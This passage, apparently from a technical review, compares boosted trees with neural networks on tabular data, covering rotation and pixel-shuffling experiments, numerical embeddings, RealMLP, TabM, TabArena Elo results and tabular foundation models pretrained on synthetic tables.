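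The second experiment changed the number of useless columns. Grinsztajn and colleagues ranked the columns of each table with a random forest and removed the least important ones. Boosted trees lost little accuracy without half of the columns and did poorly when trained on the discarded half alone, so most of those columns held little information. Removing them narrowed the gap between the ResNet and the tree-based models, and adding columns of random numbers widened it. FT-Transformer, which processes each column separately before combining them, was less sensitive to useless columns than the ResNet. One weakness is that the ranking came from a random forest, so some of the removed columns may have contained information that only a network could use.

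Finally, they rotated the data at random, so that every column became a weighted sum of all the original ones. The networks now beat the tree-based models, and the ResNet beat FT-Transformer, reversing the earlier ranking. The ResNet's own accuracy did not change, as expected from Ng's theorem, so the ranking reversed because the other models got worse. Those models lost less accuracy when the experimenters removed the less important half of the columns before rotating. Rotation mixes useless columns into the useful ones, so a tree can no longer leave them out.

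The rotation experiment measures how much trees benefit from the original columns. To measure how much a network would gain if it could use them in the same way, researchers have to change the network.

All of these results apply to a restricted kind of table. Grinsztajn and colleagues removed missing entries, category columns with more than 20 values, such as postcodes, and tables whose rows form a time series. Removing missing entries probably didn't favour the trees, because XGBoost has its own rule for handling them. Columns like postcodes could favour either trees or neural networks. The benchmark also excludes tables where a simple linear model came within 5% of both a ResNet and boosted trees, so it underrepresents tables where the choice of method hardly matters. Because it leaves out time series, it provides no direct evidence about forecasting.

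The limit of 10,000 rows matters too. When they raised it to 50,000 for the few tables that were large enough, the gap between trees and networks seemed to shrink in most cases. They did not study this trend rigorously, but it would make sense if networks can learn from data what trees assume from the start. Experiments on images have tested that idea with far more data.

### Shuffling the pixels of an image

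Shuffling pixels removes the structure that convolution relies on, just as rotation removes the structure that trees rely on. Ivan (2019), in *Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data*, rearranged the pixels of every training and test image in the same way. The table shows the accuracy of a convolutional and a fully connected network on three standard collections of small images.

| Images | Convolutional, original | Convolutional, shuffled | Fully connected, original | Fully connected, shuffled |
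|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 99.5% | 98.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 94.3% | 89.6% | 91.0% | 90.9% |
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 88.9% | 57.3% | 59.3% | 59.3% |

Shuffling the pixels makes almost no difference to the fully connected network, because its design does not depend on which pixels are neighbours. On CIFAR-10, shuffling turned the convolutional network's lead of 30 percentage points over the fully connected network into a deficit of two. The convolutional network still did much better than guessing, because each pixel position still carries some information about the object. When Ivan moved pixels only within a limited distance, accuracy fell as that distance grew. The convolutional network's lead on these images thus came almost entirely from its built-in assumptions about neighbouring pixels.

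Training on more data does not make up for a wrong assumption built into a network. In *MLP-Mixer*, Tolstikhin, Houlsby and colleagues (2021) repeated the shuffling experiment on JFT-300M, a private Google collection of 300 million labelled photographs. The accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, fell by about 75%. Mixer, a network that cuts each photograph into patches of 16 × 16 pixels and uses fully connected layers, some within each patch and others across patches, lost about 45%. When the researchers shuffled only the order of the patches and the pixels inside them, Mixer's results did not change, while ResNet-50 still lost a lot of accuracy. A convolutional filter can combine only neighbouring pixels, however many photographs it trains on.

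### Vision transformers and the amount of data

A network with looser assumptions can learn the layout of an image, given enough examples. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut photographs into patches and gave them to a transformer like words in a sentence. The position codes started out random, so the network had to learn from the data which patches were next to each other.

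Convolutional networks did better than transformers after pretraining on ImageNet, which has 1.3 million photographs. With the 303 million in JFT-300M, however, the best transformer reached 88.55% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 87.54% for a large convolutional network, and needed about a quarter as much computing for pretraining.

ImageNet and JFT-300M differ in more than size, so Dosovitskiy and colleagues also trained on random subsets of JFT-300M. A small transformer did much worse than ResNet-50 when both were trained on 9 million photographs, but better when both were trained on 90 million or more. The researchers also found that the transformer had learned similar position codes for image patches that were close together or in the same row or column. It had therefore learned from the data the grid structure that is built into a convolutional network.

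Vision transformers still have some knowledge of images built in. The patches group neighbouring pixels, and the network applies the same weights to every patch. Nguyen, Assran and colleagues (2024), in *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches*, removed the grouping by treating each pixel as a separate word. On CIFAR-100, a collection of only 60,000 small images, this raised accuracy from 83.7% with 2 × 2 patches to 86.4%. Some of the gain may come from extra computation, since there are four times as many words to process, but the result shows that a network can do without locality even on a fairly small dataset. They describe also removing weight sharing as "not yet feasible".

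A plain fully connected network has neither locality nor weight sharing. In *Scaling MLPs*, Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann (2023) trained such networks from scratch on CIFAR-10, and the best reached 75%, compared with 93% for a small convolutional network. A larger one pretrained on about 12 million other photographs reached 94%. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, the pretrained network reached only 43%, or 51% when they averaged its predictions over altered copies of each test image. The convolutional network reached 70%, but had the advantage of sharper images.

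Much of this progress depended on training with randomly flipped, cropped and blended copies of the photographs. In one comparison, the altered copies raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 70% to over 91%. Flipping and cropping teach the network that a photograph shows the same object after it is mirrored or shifted, so they supply knowledge about images through the data instead of the network's design. Few changes to a table of customer records so clearly leave the correct label the same.

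Enough data can therefore replace a built-in assumption, at least if the network is flexible enough to learn the same thing from the data. But a correct assumption need not hurt performance when data are plentiful. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) pretrained convolutional networks on about 4 billion photographs and reached 90.4% on ImageNet, matching the best transformers that others had pretrained on a similar collection with at least as much computation. They point out that many earlier comparisons used old convolutional designs. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) also reports that an updated convolutional network can compete with leading vision transformers.

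A network trained from scratch on a business table seems unlikely to benefit in the same way. In the subset experiment, the transformer needed tens of millions of photographs to pull ahead. Most public tables have fewer than 10,000 rows, and researchers can't simply pool rows from unrelated tables as they can photographs. Networks for tables therefore need either pretraining that works across dissimilar tables or better built-in assumptions.

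### Repairing networks for tables

Gorishniy, Rubachev and Babenko (2022) tried the second option in *On Embeddings for Numerical Features in Tabular Deep Learning*. They gave every numerical column its own embedding, which turns a single number into a list of numbers before the main network processes it, and tested two main kinds of embedding.

The piecewise linear encoding divides a column's range into bins and gives each value one entry per bin. For a value *x* and a bin from *a* to *b*, the entry is 0 if *x* is below the bin, 1 if it is above, and (*x* − *a*)/(*b* − *a*) if it is inside. Suppose the bins for an account balance run from 0 to 500, 500 to 1,000, 1,000 to 2,000 and 2,000 to 5,000. A balance of 1,250 becomes (1, 1, 0.25, 0). The next layer can give each bin a different weight, so the prediction can rise steeply between 500 and 1,000 and stay level elsewhere. The bins can contain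 equal numbers of rows, or they can come from a small decision tree fitted to that column alone.

The periodic embedding replaces *x* with a set of waves, sin(2π*cx*) and cos(2π*cx*), and training adjusts the frequencies *c*. A small layer then combines the waves. The network therefore starts with high-frequency waves, which it would otherwise learn slowly because of spectral bias.

Gorishniy and colleagues tested the embeddings on eleven tables with between about 10,000 and 1.2 million rows, favouring tables where boosted trees had been ahead. They combined several trained copies of each model and ranked the 17 resulting ensembles on every table, with 1 as the best rank. Periodic embeddings improved the average rank of a plain fully connected network from 8.5 to 3.0, and that of a ResNet from 6.7 to 3.2. Two boosted-tree programs, XGBoost and CatBoost, averaged 4.6 and 3.6. The ranks varied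 a lot between tables, so the order of the top models means little, but the networks with periodic embeddings had caught up with boosted trees.

As a check, they also gave periodic features to XGBoost on three tables, and its performance did not improve. A tree can already change its prediction sharply at any value in a column, so the periodic features added nothing useful. The embeddings seem to correct a weakness specific to how neural networks learn.

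Grinsztajn and colleagues suspect that much of the benefit comes from treating each column separately, which breaks rotation invariance. One of the simpler variants partly tests this by passing each column through its own linear layer, without bins or waves. This layer can be merged into the next one after training, so it doesn't change which functions the network can represent, and any gain has to come from training. The variant did slightly better than the plain network on nine of the eleven tables, but the richer embeddings often helped much more. On California Housing, a table of house prices, the linear layer reduced the error from 0.495 to 0.475, and a piecewise encoding reduced it to 0.439. On Adult, a census table, accuracy rose from 85.4% to 85.6% with the linear layer and to 87.0% with the periodic embedding. Treating columns separately therefore seems to help a little, while most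 of the improvement on these two tables came from making irregular relations easier to fit.

The fix worked on these tables, and later designs adopted it. *TabR* (2023), a network that also looks up similar training rows, uses these embeddings and adds a lighter version of the periodic ones. But eleven tables are a small sample, and the comparison did not include the computation needed to run each model, which can still be greater for networks than for boosted trees.

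### Planted signals in noisy time series

Nobody knows how much of a real sales series is predictable, so it is hard to tell how much of the signal a forecasting model has missed. Garcia and Remy (2026), in *Statistical benchmarking of transformer models in low signal-to-noise time-series forecasting*, avoided this problem by simulating ten related series, each with 20 feature columns of random numbers. Each target value was the sum of noise and a signal computed from some of those columns. The strength of the signal is ρ, the correlation between the target and the best possible forecast. At ρ = 0.10, the signal accounts for only 1% of the target's variance.

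The models had 2,500 time steps for training, about as many as the working days in ten years, and could look back over ten steps. A transformer applied attention along time and across series in turn. Boosted trees, a fully connected network, and Lasso (linear regression with an L1 penalty) instead received all 2,000 recent values (10 steps × 10 series × 20 columns) as one row. For ρ = 0.10, the table gives the correlation between each model's forecasts and the planted signal, with a correlation of 1 being perfect.

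| Planted signal | Lasso | Boosted trees | Fully connected | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of the series' own columns | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| The same, one step later | 0.81 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Weighted sum of columns from other series | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| One column, with its sign set by another column | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | 0.12 |
| Columns from other series, one step later | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.00 |

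Lasso was far ahead on the first two signals, which fit its assumptions exactly because they are linear and depend on only ten of the 2,000 inputs. With a stronger signal of ρ = 0.50, boosted trees reached 0.89 on both, ahead of the transformer at about 0.7. At ρ = 0.02, no model exceeded 0.05 on any signal.

Only the transformer detected the signal in which one column determines whether another has a positive or negative effect. Garcia and Remy attribute the failure of boosted trees and the fully connected network to the large number of inputs. For trees, greedy splitting is probably another reason. Neither column has an average effect by itself, so splitting on just one of them is no more useful than splitting on an irrelevant column. However, the transformer almost completely missed delayed signals from another series, even at ρ = 0.50, and Garcia and Remy do not explain why.

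They also planted all five signals at once. At ρ = 0.20, Lasso's forecasts had a correlation of 0.61 with the combined signal, compared with 0.26 for boosted trees, 0.23 for the transformer and 0.14 for the fully connected network. Lasso's correlation came almost entirely from the two signals that suited it, while the transformer picked up a little of four of the five.

The simulated series have no trends, seasons or sudden changes, and the comparison includes none of the classical forecasting formulas designed for trends and seasons. The boosted trees also received only raw inputs, whereas a forecaster would normally prepare more useful columns for them. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what each model can detect in heavy noise than of which would perform best on real sales data.

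Garcia and Remy also directly tested the value of a correct assumption. The planted signal was again a weighted sum of the series' own columns, one step later. They fixed one transformer's attention over time to the correct step and let another transformer learn its own. With a very weak signal (ρ = 0.015), the fixed version scored 0.096 and the learned one 0.017. At ρ = 0.10 the scores were almost equal, 0.469 and 0.455. Discarding any attention weight below a tenth of the largest one for the same position raised the score at the weakest signal only to 0.025, so most of the benefit depended on knowing the right step in advance.

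## Head-to-head comparisons on tables: models trained from scratch

The smoothing, rotation and embedding experiments identified weaknesses of neural networks on tables. To find out how often these weaknesses decide the outcome, researchers run many methods on the same collection of tables, with the same rules for splitting the data, tuning the models and scoring the results. The comparison shows which method does best on average under those rules, but not why, because two methods usually differ in many ways at once. The average also depends on which tables the researchers choose and how much tuning they allow.

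### Two studies of eleven datasets in 2021

Shwartz-Ziv and Armon tested four networks that had a reputation for beating tree ensembles. TabNet uses attention to select a few columns at each of several steps. NODE is built from decision trees with softened splits, so that gradient descent can train them. DNF-Net imitates logical rules made of "and" and "or". 1D-CNN mixes the columns into a longer list and runs a convolution along it.

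"Tabular Data: Deep Learning Is Not All You Need" used three datasets from each of the papers that introduced TabNet, NODE and DNF-Net, plus two that none of those papers had used. The datasets had between 7,000 and about a million rows. Every model received 1,000 steps of automated tuning on every dataset, starting from the settings in its original paper.

On six of the nine borrowed datasets, the network whose paper had used the dataset had a lower average error than XGBoost. On datasets their own papers had not used, the same three networks beat XGBoost in only four of 24 cases. Shwartz-Ziv and Armon also measured how far each model's error was above that of the best model for each dataset. On datasets new to the network, the average gap ranged from 7.6% for 1D-CNN to 14.2% for NODE, compared with 3.3% for XGBoost.

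The networks' scores on their own datasets matched the published ones, so faulty re-implementation does not explain their drop on other datasets. Shwartz-Ziv and Armon suggest that designers may have picked datasets that suited their network, or tuned it more thoroughly on them. Selection seems more likely, since every network received the same 1,000 tuning steps on every dataset, but designers may also have designed the network itself to suit those datasets.

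Averaging the predictions of XGBoost and all four networks reduced the average shortfall to 2.3%. Averaging the networks' predictions without XGBoost left a shortfall of 6.9%. Networks that were weaker on their own could therefore correct some of XGBoost's errors.

In *Revisiting Deep Learning Models for Tabular Data*, Gorishniy, Rubachev and colleagues (2021) examined whether specialised networks were better than simple ones. They tuned nine networks, including a simple ResNet, on eleven datasets of about 20,000 to 1.2 million rows, and trained each tuned network 15 times from different random starting points. Erickson and colleagues put the tuning budget at 100 settings per model.

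FT-Transformer, which the study introduced, had the best average rank, 1.8 among nine models. The ResNet came next with 3.3, ahead of NODE at 3.9. A plain fully connected network averaged 4.8, and TabNet came last with 7.5. A well-tuned standard network could thus match most of the new designs from the previous several years.

Gorishniy and colleagues then compared the networks with boosted trees, averaging five trained copies of every model. With default settings, FT-Transformer beat both XGBoost and CatBoost on nine of the eleven datasets. Tuning helped the trees more. On California Housing, it cut XGBoost's error from 0.462 to 0.431, but FT-Transformer's only from 0.454 to 0.448. On a dataset of Yahoo search queries, XGBoost's error fell from 0.761 to 0.732, while FT-Transformer's stayed at 0.747. After tuning, boosted trees led on four datasets, one by a very small margin.

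They warned against concluding from this that networks are better, because their collection of datasets slightly favoured problems that suit networks. One dataset came from images, and its 1,000 classes made boosted trees train too slowly to tune. Another consisted of measurements of sound recordings.

Five datasets appear in some version in both studies. On four of them, the best network had a lower error than boosted trees both times, often by a small margin. On the fifth, a web search dataset, trees were slightly ahead in both. The studies' different overall verdicts therefore come mainly from the remaining datasets and from how the researchers counted results. Shwartz-Ziv and Armon judged each network across all the datasets new to it, and none won consistently. FT-Transformer, which they did not test, beat the trees on all four of the shared datasets where networks did better.

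### Datasets on which the choice matters

Replacing two or three datasets in a comparison of eleven can change the result. In *When Do Neural Nets Outperform Boosted Trees on Tabular Data?*, McElfresh, Khandagale and colleagues (2023) ran 19 methods on 176 classification datasets of 32 to just over a million rows. They trained 538,650 models in total, using ten train-test splits per dataset and up to 30 settings per method, with a limit of ten hours per split.

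CatBoost had the best average rank, 5.5 out of 19, on the 98 datasets where nearly all the methods finished without running out of time or memory. A pretrained network, TabPFN, came second, followed by XGBoost at 6.9. The best networks trained from scratch were ResNet at 7.7 and SAINT and NODE, both at 7.9. Almost every method came first on at least one dataset and last on another, so average rank doesn't reliably predict how well a method will do on a particular table.

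McElfresh and colleagues also measured how much the choice between trees and networks mattered. For each dataset, they took the gap in performance between the best boosted trees and the best network, both with default settings. They compared this gap with the improvement from trying 30 settings of CatBoost. On about a third of the datasets, tuning CatBoost made at least as much difference as choosing between the two families.

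Many wins were also tiny. The researchers rescaled accuracy on each dataset so that the worst method scored 0 and the best scored 1. When a good result meant scoring at least 0.99, boosted trees, networks and simple baselines such as logistic regression each reached the threshold on many datasets. When the threshold was 0.9999, boosted trees were the only family to reach it on most datasets. Rankings give these narrow wins full weight, though few users would notice them.

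Boosted trees did relatively better on large datasets and on those with many rows per column. They also did relatively better on irregular datasets, where some columns are heavily skewed or contain extreme values, which fits the idea that trees cope well with awkward columns. But the relationships are weak. The strongest correlation in the researchers' summary, between the number of rows and LightGBM's performance, accounts for only about a tenth of the variation between datasets. The researchers also searched a library of 965 dataset properties, so some of the correlations may be due to chance.

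McElfresh and colleagues' finding on size seems to conflict with that of Grinsztajn and colleagues, who found that the trees' lead appeared to shrink as training sets grew. Grinsztajn and colleagues added rows to the same tables, while McElfresh and colleagues compared different tables, which may differ in much more than size. The limits on computing time may also have hurt networks more on the largest tables.

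McElfresh and colleagues collected 36 hard datasets into a benchmark called TabZilla. They chose datasets on which simple baselines did poorly and only a few methods came close to the best. Boosted trees won most of these, so the researchers added others on which trees did badly. Boosted trees come first on 23 of the 36, but this proportion is weak evidence about tables in general, because the researchers chose the datasets based on how the methods performed.

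*A Closer Look at Deep Learning Methods on Tabular Datasets* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to over 300 datasets, including regression problems, where the target is a number. The collection is known as TALENT, after software that runs more than 20 networks for tables through one interface (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2024, *TALENT*). *Xiaomi-TabLDM* (2026), a report on a pretrained model, still uses the collection as a benchmark and lists 120 datasets with two classes, 80 with more than two and 100 regression problems.

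Ranks varied between datasets, but Ye and colleagues found that the top methods mostly came from a small group, whichever measure they used. A collection of 300 datasets depends less on any one researcher's preferences, but it is harder to inspect by hand. Erickson and colleagues later judged only 39 of the 300 suitable for their own benchmark.

### RealMLP: better settings for a plain network

As of 2024, boosted trees still beat neural networks on average in the largest comparisons. Holzmüller, Grinsztajn and Steinwart (2024), in *Better by Default*, tried to close the gap by improving a plain fully connected network with three hidden layers. They made about a dozen small changes and looked for default settings that worked well across 118 datasets. They then tested the result, RealMLP, on 90 other datasets of 1,000 to 500,000 rows each. They also used the original 118 datasets to improve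 the default settings for boosted trees.

RealMLP first rescales each numerical column. It subtracts the median and divides by the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, which gives a value *z*. Then it computes

*f*(*z*) = *z* / √(1 + (*z*/3)²)

which always lies between −3 and 3. Suppose the median account balance is 1,000 and the distance between the percentiles is 2,000. A balance of 3,000 gives *z* = 1 and becomes 0.95. A balance of ten million gives *z* ≈ 5,000 and becomes almost exactly 3, so it no longer swamps the other columns.

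RealMLP next gives each number a periodic embedding, similar to those described earlier, but also keeps the original value. A scaling layer then multiplies each input by its own weight, which training adjusts faster than the other weights. This lets the network reduce a useless column's influence before mixing the columns together. In the theory of rotation invariance, a similar product of two weights helps a network pick out relevant columns.

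Holzmüller and colleagues undid the changes one at a time and readjusted only the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. The table shows how much the average error rose each time.

| Change to RealMLP | Rise in classification error | Rise in regression error |
|---|---|---|
| No embeddings for numbers | 2.3% | 20.6% |
| Standard value for how long Adam remembers past gradients | 2.0% | 22.8% |
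| Constant learning rate | 1.8% | 13.5% |
| No scaling layer | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| Standard random starting weights | 0.9% | 1.2% |

The embeddings and the scaling layer address weaknesses specific to tables, but ordinary training details mattered about as much. The effects on regression were large partly because the settings depend on one another. With a weaker penalty on large weights, removing the embeddings or restoring Adam's standard value hurt performance less. The researchers also measured these effects on the same datasets they had used to choose the settings.

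On the 90 test datasets, RealMLP with its default settings had a lower average error than boosted trees. On the benchmark of Grinsztajn and colleagues, it was about level with CatBoost on regression and behind it on classification. Boosted trees did better when the researchers replaced accuracy with AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones. One of RealMLP's changes is to train on labels moved slightly away from 0 and 1, which improves accuracy but can harm this ranking.

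### TabM: 32 networks in one

Boosted trees combine many weak models, and networks also improve when researchers average the predictions of several trained copies. However, training and storing each copy takes more compute and memory. In *TabM*, Gorishniy, Kotelnikov and Babenko (2024) built a network that behaves like 32 fully connected networks that share most of their weights.

In each layer, all 32 members use the same grid of weights *W*. Member *i* also has three short lists of its own, *r*, *s* and *b*, and computes

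output(*i*) = *s*(*i*) · *W*(*r*(*i*) · *x*) + *b*(*i*)

where the dots multiply two lists entry by entry. For a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, the shared grid holds 65,536 weights and each member adds only 768 numbers. The whole layer therefore needs about 90,000 numbers, compared with about 2.1 million for 32 separate layers.

The list *r* in the first layer matters most. It starts with random values of 1 and −1, so every member receives a different version of the columns before the network mixes them. Performance fell when Gorishniy and colleagues removed only this list, and rose slightly when they kept it and removed all the others. The final design keeps all the lists but starts the other multipliers at 1, so the members differ at first only in how they receive the columns.

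All members train together, and training stops when their average prediction is best on the validation data. Each member alone overfits and predicts rather poorly, but the average does well. Sharing weights gave better results than training 32 separate sets of weights in parallel, so making the model smaller also helped reduce overfitting.

Gorishniy and colleagues tested TabM on 46 datasets with between 1,800 and 723,000 training rows. For nine of them, they used splits designed to match real use, such as testing on later records. On average, TabM did best among the networks in the study, and it was competitive with boosted trees. As in 2021, simple networks with careful training also compared well with a more elaborate design. Averaging 32 separately trained plain networks gave better results than FT-Transformer.

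### TabArena and the Elo scale

RealMLP and TabM had both done well in their own designers' tests, so the next step was an outside test. For TabArena, Erickson and colleagues examined 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks and kept 51. Their criteria included a real prediction task, between 500 and 250,000 training rows, and a problem for which a random split is appropriate.

For datasets with fewer than 2,500 rows, they split the data into three parts, used each part once as test data, and repeated this ten times with new random splits. For larger datasets, they repeated it three times. This gave 30 test results for each smaller dataset and nine for each larger one, compared with one per dataset in several earlier studies.

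Within each training set, they divided the rows into eight parts and trained eight copies of a model, each leaving out a different part for validation. They then combined the copies' predictions. For most models, they did this with one default setting and 200 random ones. The default score uses the default setting, and the tuned score uses the setting with the best validation results. For the ensembled score, they combined predictions from several settings of the same model in a weighted average that did well on the validation data. In all, they trained about 25 million models, which took some 15 years of computing time.

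TabArena summarises the results as Elo ratings, which originated in chess. For every dataset and every pair of methods, the method with the lower error wins. The ratings are chosen to fit these wins as well as possible, with a default random forest fixed at 1,000. If one method leads another by *D* points, its expected win rate is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

A lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of 10 to 1, or 91%.

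| Model | Type | Default | Tuned | Tuned and ensembled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP | Network | 1246 | 1349 | 1569 |
| TabM | Network | 1348 | 1455 | 1552 |
| LightGBM | Boosted trees | 1206 | 1450 | 1532 |
| CatBoost | Boosted trees | 1432 | 1475 | 1489 |
| XGBoost | Boosted trees | 1229 | 1409 | 1446 |
| Random forest | Trees | 1000 | 1150 | 1201 |

With default settings, CatBoost leads RealMLP by 186 Elo points, which gives it an expected win rate of about 74%. After tuning and ensembling, RealMLP leads CatBoost by 80 points and has an expected win rate of 61%. Both comparisons use the same datasets and basic methods.

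CatBoost ranks first when the models are only tuned, and the two networks, RealMLP and TabM, pass it only when the models are also ensembled. Ensembling adds 220 points to RealMLP's rating but only 14 to CatBoost's. In 2021, Gorishniy and colleagues expected networks to gain more from ensembling because boosted trees are already a sum of many models. But LightGBM, which also uses boosted trees, gains 82 points, nearly as many as TabM, so this can't be the whole explanation.

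The top method's lead is small compared with the uncertainty. The 95% intervals extend about 25 points either way, and those of RealMLP and LightGBM overlap. In significance tests, the group of statistically indistinguishable top methods always included at least one neural network and one boosted-tree method.

Elo also gives a narrow win the same weight as a wide one. Erickson and colleagues therefore report the average percentage by which the best method's error is lower than a given method's. After ensembling, this figure is 6.4% for RealMLP, 7.6% for CatBoost and 8.3% for LightGBM, which puts CatBoost ahead of LightGBM and reverses their Elo order.

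Networks needed more computing time than boosted trees to reach their ratings. Training and tuning RealMLP took a median of about 6,600 seconds per 1,000 rows, compared with 417 for LightGBM. The ensembled RealMLP needed about ten seconds to predict 1,000 rows, while a single tuned CatBoost model needed 0.08. CatBoost with default settings trained in about seven seconds per 1,000 rows and still had a higher rating than a tuned RealMLP without ensembling.

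Hardware affected the results too. TabM ran on a GPU, where almost every setting finished within the one-hour limit. On a CPU, about 16% of its runs hit the limit, which would probably have lowered its rating.

Holzmüller helped create both TabArena and RealMLP, so the benchmark is not a fully independent test of that model. Erickson and colleagues also set the tuning ranges for RealMLP and TabM with those models' designers, but for boosted trees they used ranges from earlier work and their own choices. They disclose these ties and publish the code and results, so others can check whether different ranges would improve the boosted trees' results.

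### How datasets and tuning changed earlier verdicts

The choice of datasets most clearly affected the results for the networks that Shwartz-Ziv and Armon tested. The effect a fairer selection would have had on the other early results is less clear. Each of the 2021 studies used eleven datasets, only one of which was suitable by Erickson and colleagues' criteria.

Tuning favoured boosted trees in one comparison and networks in another. In 2021, it changed the winner on two of the eleven datasets from FT-Transformer to boosted trees. In TabArena, networks came out slightly ahead after a larger search and ensembling. Of 13 earlier benchmark studies that Erickson and colleagues reviewed, nine chose settings on a single validation set, and only one ensembled the tuned configurations of each model. When Erickson and colleagues repeated the TabArena comparison with a single validation set, every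 model did worse, and models with built-in averaging rose in the ranking.

Light hyperparameter tuning can also make boosted trees look weaker than they are. In the comparison by McElfresh and colleagues, which tried up to 30 settings and used no ensembling, LightGBM ranked behind ResNet and random forest. In TabArena, it finished 331 points ahead of random forest. Tuning may not explain all the change, since more than half of the 98 datasets used for the earlier ranking had 1,250 rows or fewer.

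Applying the same training rules to every network can still favour some of them. To compare designs fairly, Gorishniy and colleagues in 2021 left out extra training techniques, including schedules that vary the learning rate, but RealMLP later improved considerably with such a schedule. Holzmüller and colleagues did not try to equalise training details, so they caution against reading their results as a comparison of designs.

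RealMLP's scaling layer and embeddings fit the view that networks had lacked suitable assumptions about tables, while its training settings suggest years of insufficient tuning. TabArena rates RealMLP as a whole and can't separate these contributions, so it is difficult to say why networks caught up.

The results count against the strongest version of the claim that networks needed pretraining, because RealMLP and TabM start with fresh weights on every table. However, RealMLP carries over settings that worked well on 118 other tables. Boosted-tree programs also have defaults that reflect earlier experience.

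Erickson and colleagues consider the choice between trees and networks a false one. They simulated an ensemble that could draw on every model in TabArena, and it beat each model on its own, with both trees and networks contributing. The combination of XGBoost and four networks had given a similar result in 2021, when the networks were much weaker. Trees and networks still make partly different errors on the same tables, even where their average scores are nearly equal.

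## Tabular foundation models: whether pretraining closes the gap

RealMLP and TabM caught up with boosted trees even though they are trained from scratch on each table. Tabular foundation models instead use weights pretrained on millions of other tables. In autumn 2026, the strongest led tuned boosted trees on TabArena by more than 300 Elo points. Most were pretrained only on synthetic tables, so their results also help show what earlier networks for tables lacked.

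### Learning to predict from synthetic tables

Qu and colleagues describe the process in detail for Kumo Tabular, an open model from the chip maker NVIDIA. Their generator extends the one behind an earlier open model, which some of the same researchers presented in *TabICLv2* (2026). The program makes each table in six steps:

1. It draws the table's size, column types and other settings at random.
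2. It draws a random causal graph, which is a set of points joined by arrows that never form a loop, and assigns the target and every column to a point. A column can therefore be a cause or an effect of the target. Points without a column act as hidden causes.
3. It computes a value at every point for each row. Points with no incoming arrow get random values. Every other point combines the values of its parents through random functions, such as small neural networks, tree ensembles and smooth random curves.
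4. It turns these values into columns. Some become categories, and others become noisy measurements or whole-number counts.
5. It makes the table messier. About a quarter of tables lose some of their entries, and 30% get blocks of correlated columns.
6. It checks whether a small ensemble of trees can predict the target better than the average does. If not, it discards the table and draws another.

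One of these tables might have a hidden cause that affects two columns and the target, much as unrecorded money trouble can lead to missed payments, a low balance and a default. But the columns have no names, and their numbers don't stand for anything.

As with TabPFN, the network then learns to predict hidden labels, with new tables at every step. The largest Kumo Tabular classifier trained for 1,078,000 steps of 128 tables each, or about 138 million tables.

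### Why this approximates Bayesian prediction

Bayesian prediction starts from a prior, which assigns a probability to every process that might have produced the data. Here the generator sets the prior. Write φ for a process and *p*(φ) for how often the generator draws it. Given the labelled rows *D* and the inputs *x* of a new row, the ideal prediction for its label *y* averages over all processes and gives more weight to those that agree with the labelled rows:

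*p*(*y* | *x*, *D*) = Σ *p*(*y* | *x*, φ) · *p*(φ | *D*)

For a realistic generator there are far too many processes to compute this sum, as Neuralk-AI's *Seldon TFM family* (2026), a report on another group of pretrained models, points out. Training approximates it indirectly. The loss on a hidden label is −log *q*(*y*), where *q*(*y*) is the probability that the network gave to the correct answer. Over all the synthetic tables that contain the same *D* and *x*, the average loss is

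−Σ *p*(*y* | *x*, *D*) · log *q*(*y*)

with the sum running over the possible labels. This is smallest when *q* equals *p*(*y* | *x*, *D*). The network therefore reaches its lowest possible loss by making the Bayesian prediction, even though nobody ever computes that prediction for it.

Suppose a generator draws only two processes, equally often. In process A, customers with more than one missed payment default with probability 0.9. In process B, missed payments make no difference and half of all customers default. The labelled rows contain three customers with more than one missed payment, all of whom defaulted. The chance of this is 0.9³ = 0.729 under A and 0.5³ = 0.125 under B, so the probability of A rises from 0.5 to 0.729/(0.729 + 0.125) = 0.85. For a fourth such customer, the Bayesian prediction is 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.84. Simple counting would give 100%, which is far more certainty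 than three cases justify.

For numerical targets, Kumo Tabular predicts 999 quantiles, the values that the target should stay below 0.1%, 0.2% and so on up to 99.9% of the time. Each quantile has its own loss. For the 90% quantile, a guess that is 10 too low gives a loss of 9 and a guess that is 10 too high gives a loss of 1, so the average loss is smallest at the value that the target stays below 90% of the time.

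The argument guarantees good predictions only for tables like those from the generator, and only if the network is large enough and trained for long enough. Neuralk-AI notes that success on a real table depends on how closely the table resembles the synthetic ones. The generator therefore supplies the model's inductive bias.

### From cells to rows to a prediction

Several leading models of 2026 share a similar design, including Kumo Tabular and TabFM, a Google model that Kong, Louidor Ilan and colleagues (2026), in *TabFM*, describe. The largest Kumo Tabular model works as follows:

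- **Cell embedding.** Each cell becomes a list of 256 numbers. The model passes the value through waves with learned frequencies, much like the periodic embeddings that helped earlier networks fit irregular relations. It also mixes in two other cells from the same row and, for labelled rows, the label.
- **Column attention.** Cells exchange information within each column, which can reveal, for example, whether 2,310 is a high balance in this table. To save computation, 256 learned summary points collect information from the labelled cells, and every cell in the column then attends to those points.
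- **Row attention.** Cells exchange information within each row, so the model can combine age with balance. Column and row attention alternate six times.
- **Row compression.** Four extra entries in each row take part in row attention and gather its contents. Joined together, they form one list of 1,024 numbers, however many columns the table has.
- **In-context prediction.** A 24-layer transformer processes these lists. Labelled rows attend to one another, and each test row attends only to the labelled rows. The output is a set of class scores or the 999 quantiles.

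Developers now compress each row before comparing it with the others, because this reduces computation. The work of processing *n* labelled rows with *m* columns then grows in proportion to *n*² + *nm*². With 10,000 rows and 100 columns, each term is 100 million, ignoring constant factors. TabPFN v2, which Hollmann and colleagues published in 2025, kept a separate entry for every cell throughout, so its attention between rows grew with *mn*², or 10 billion on the same table.

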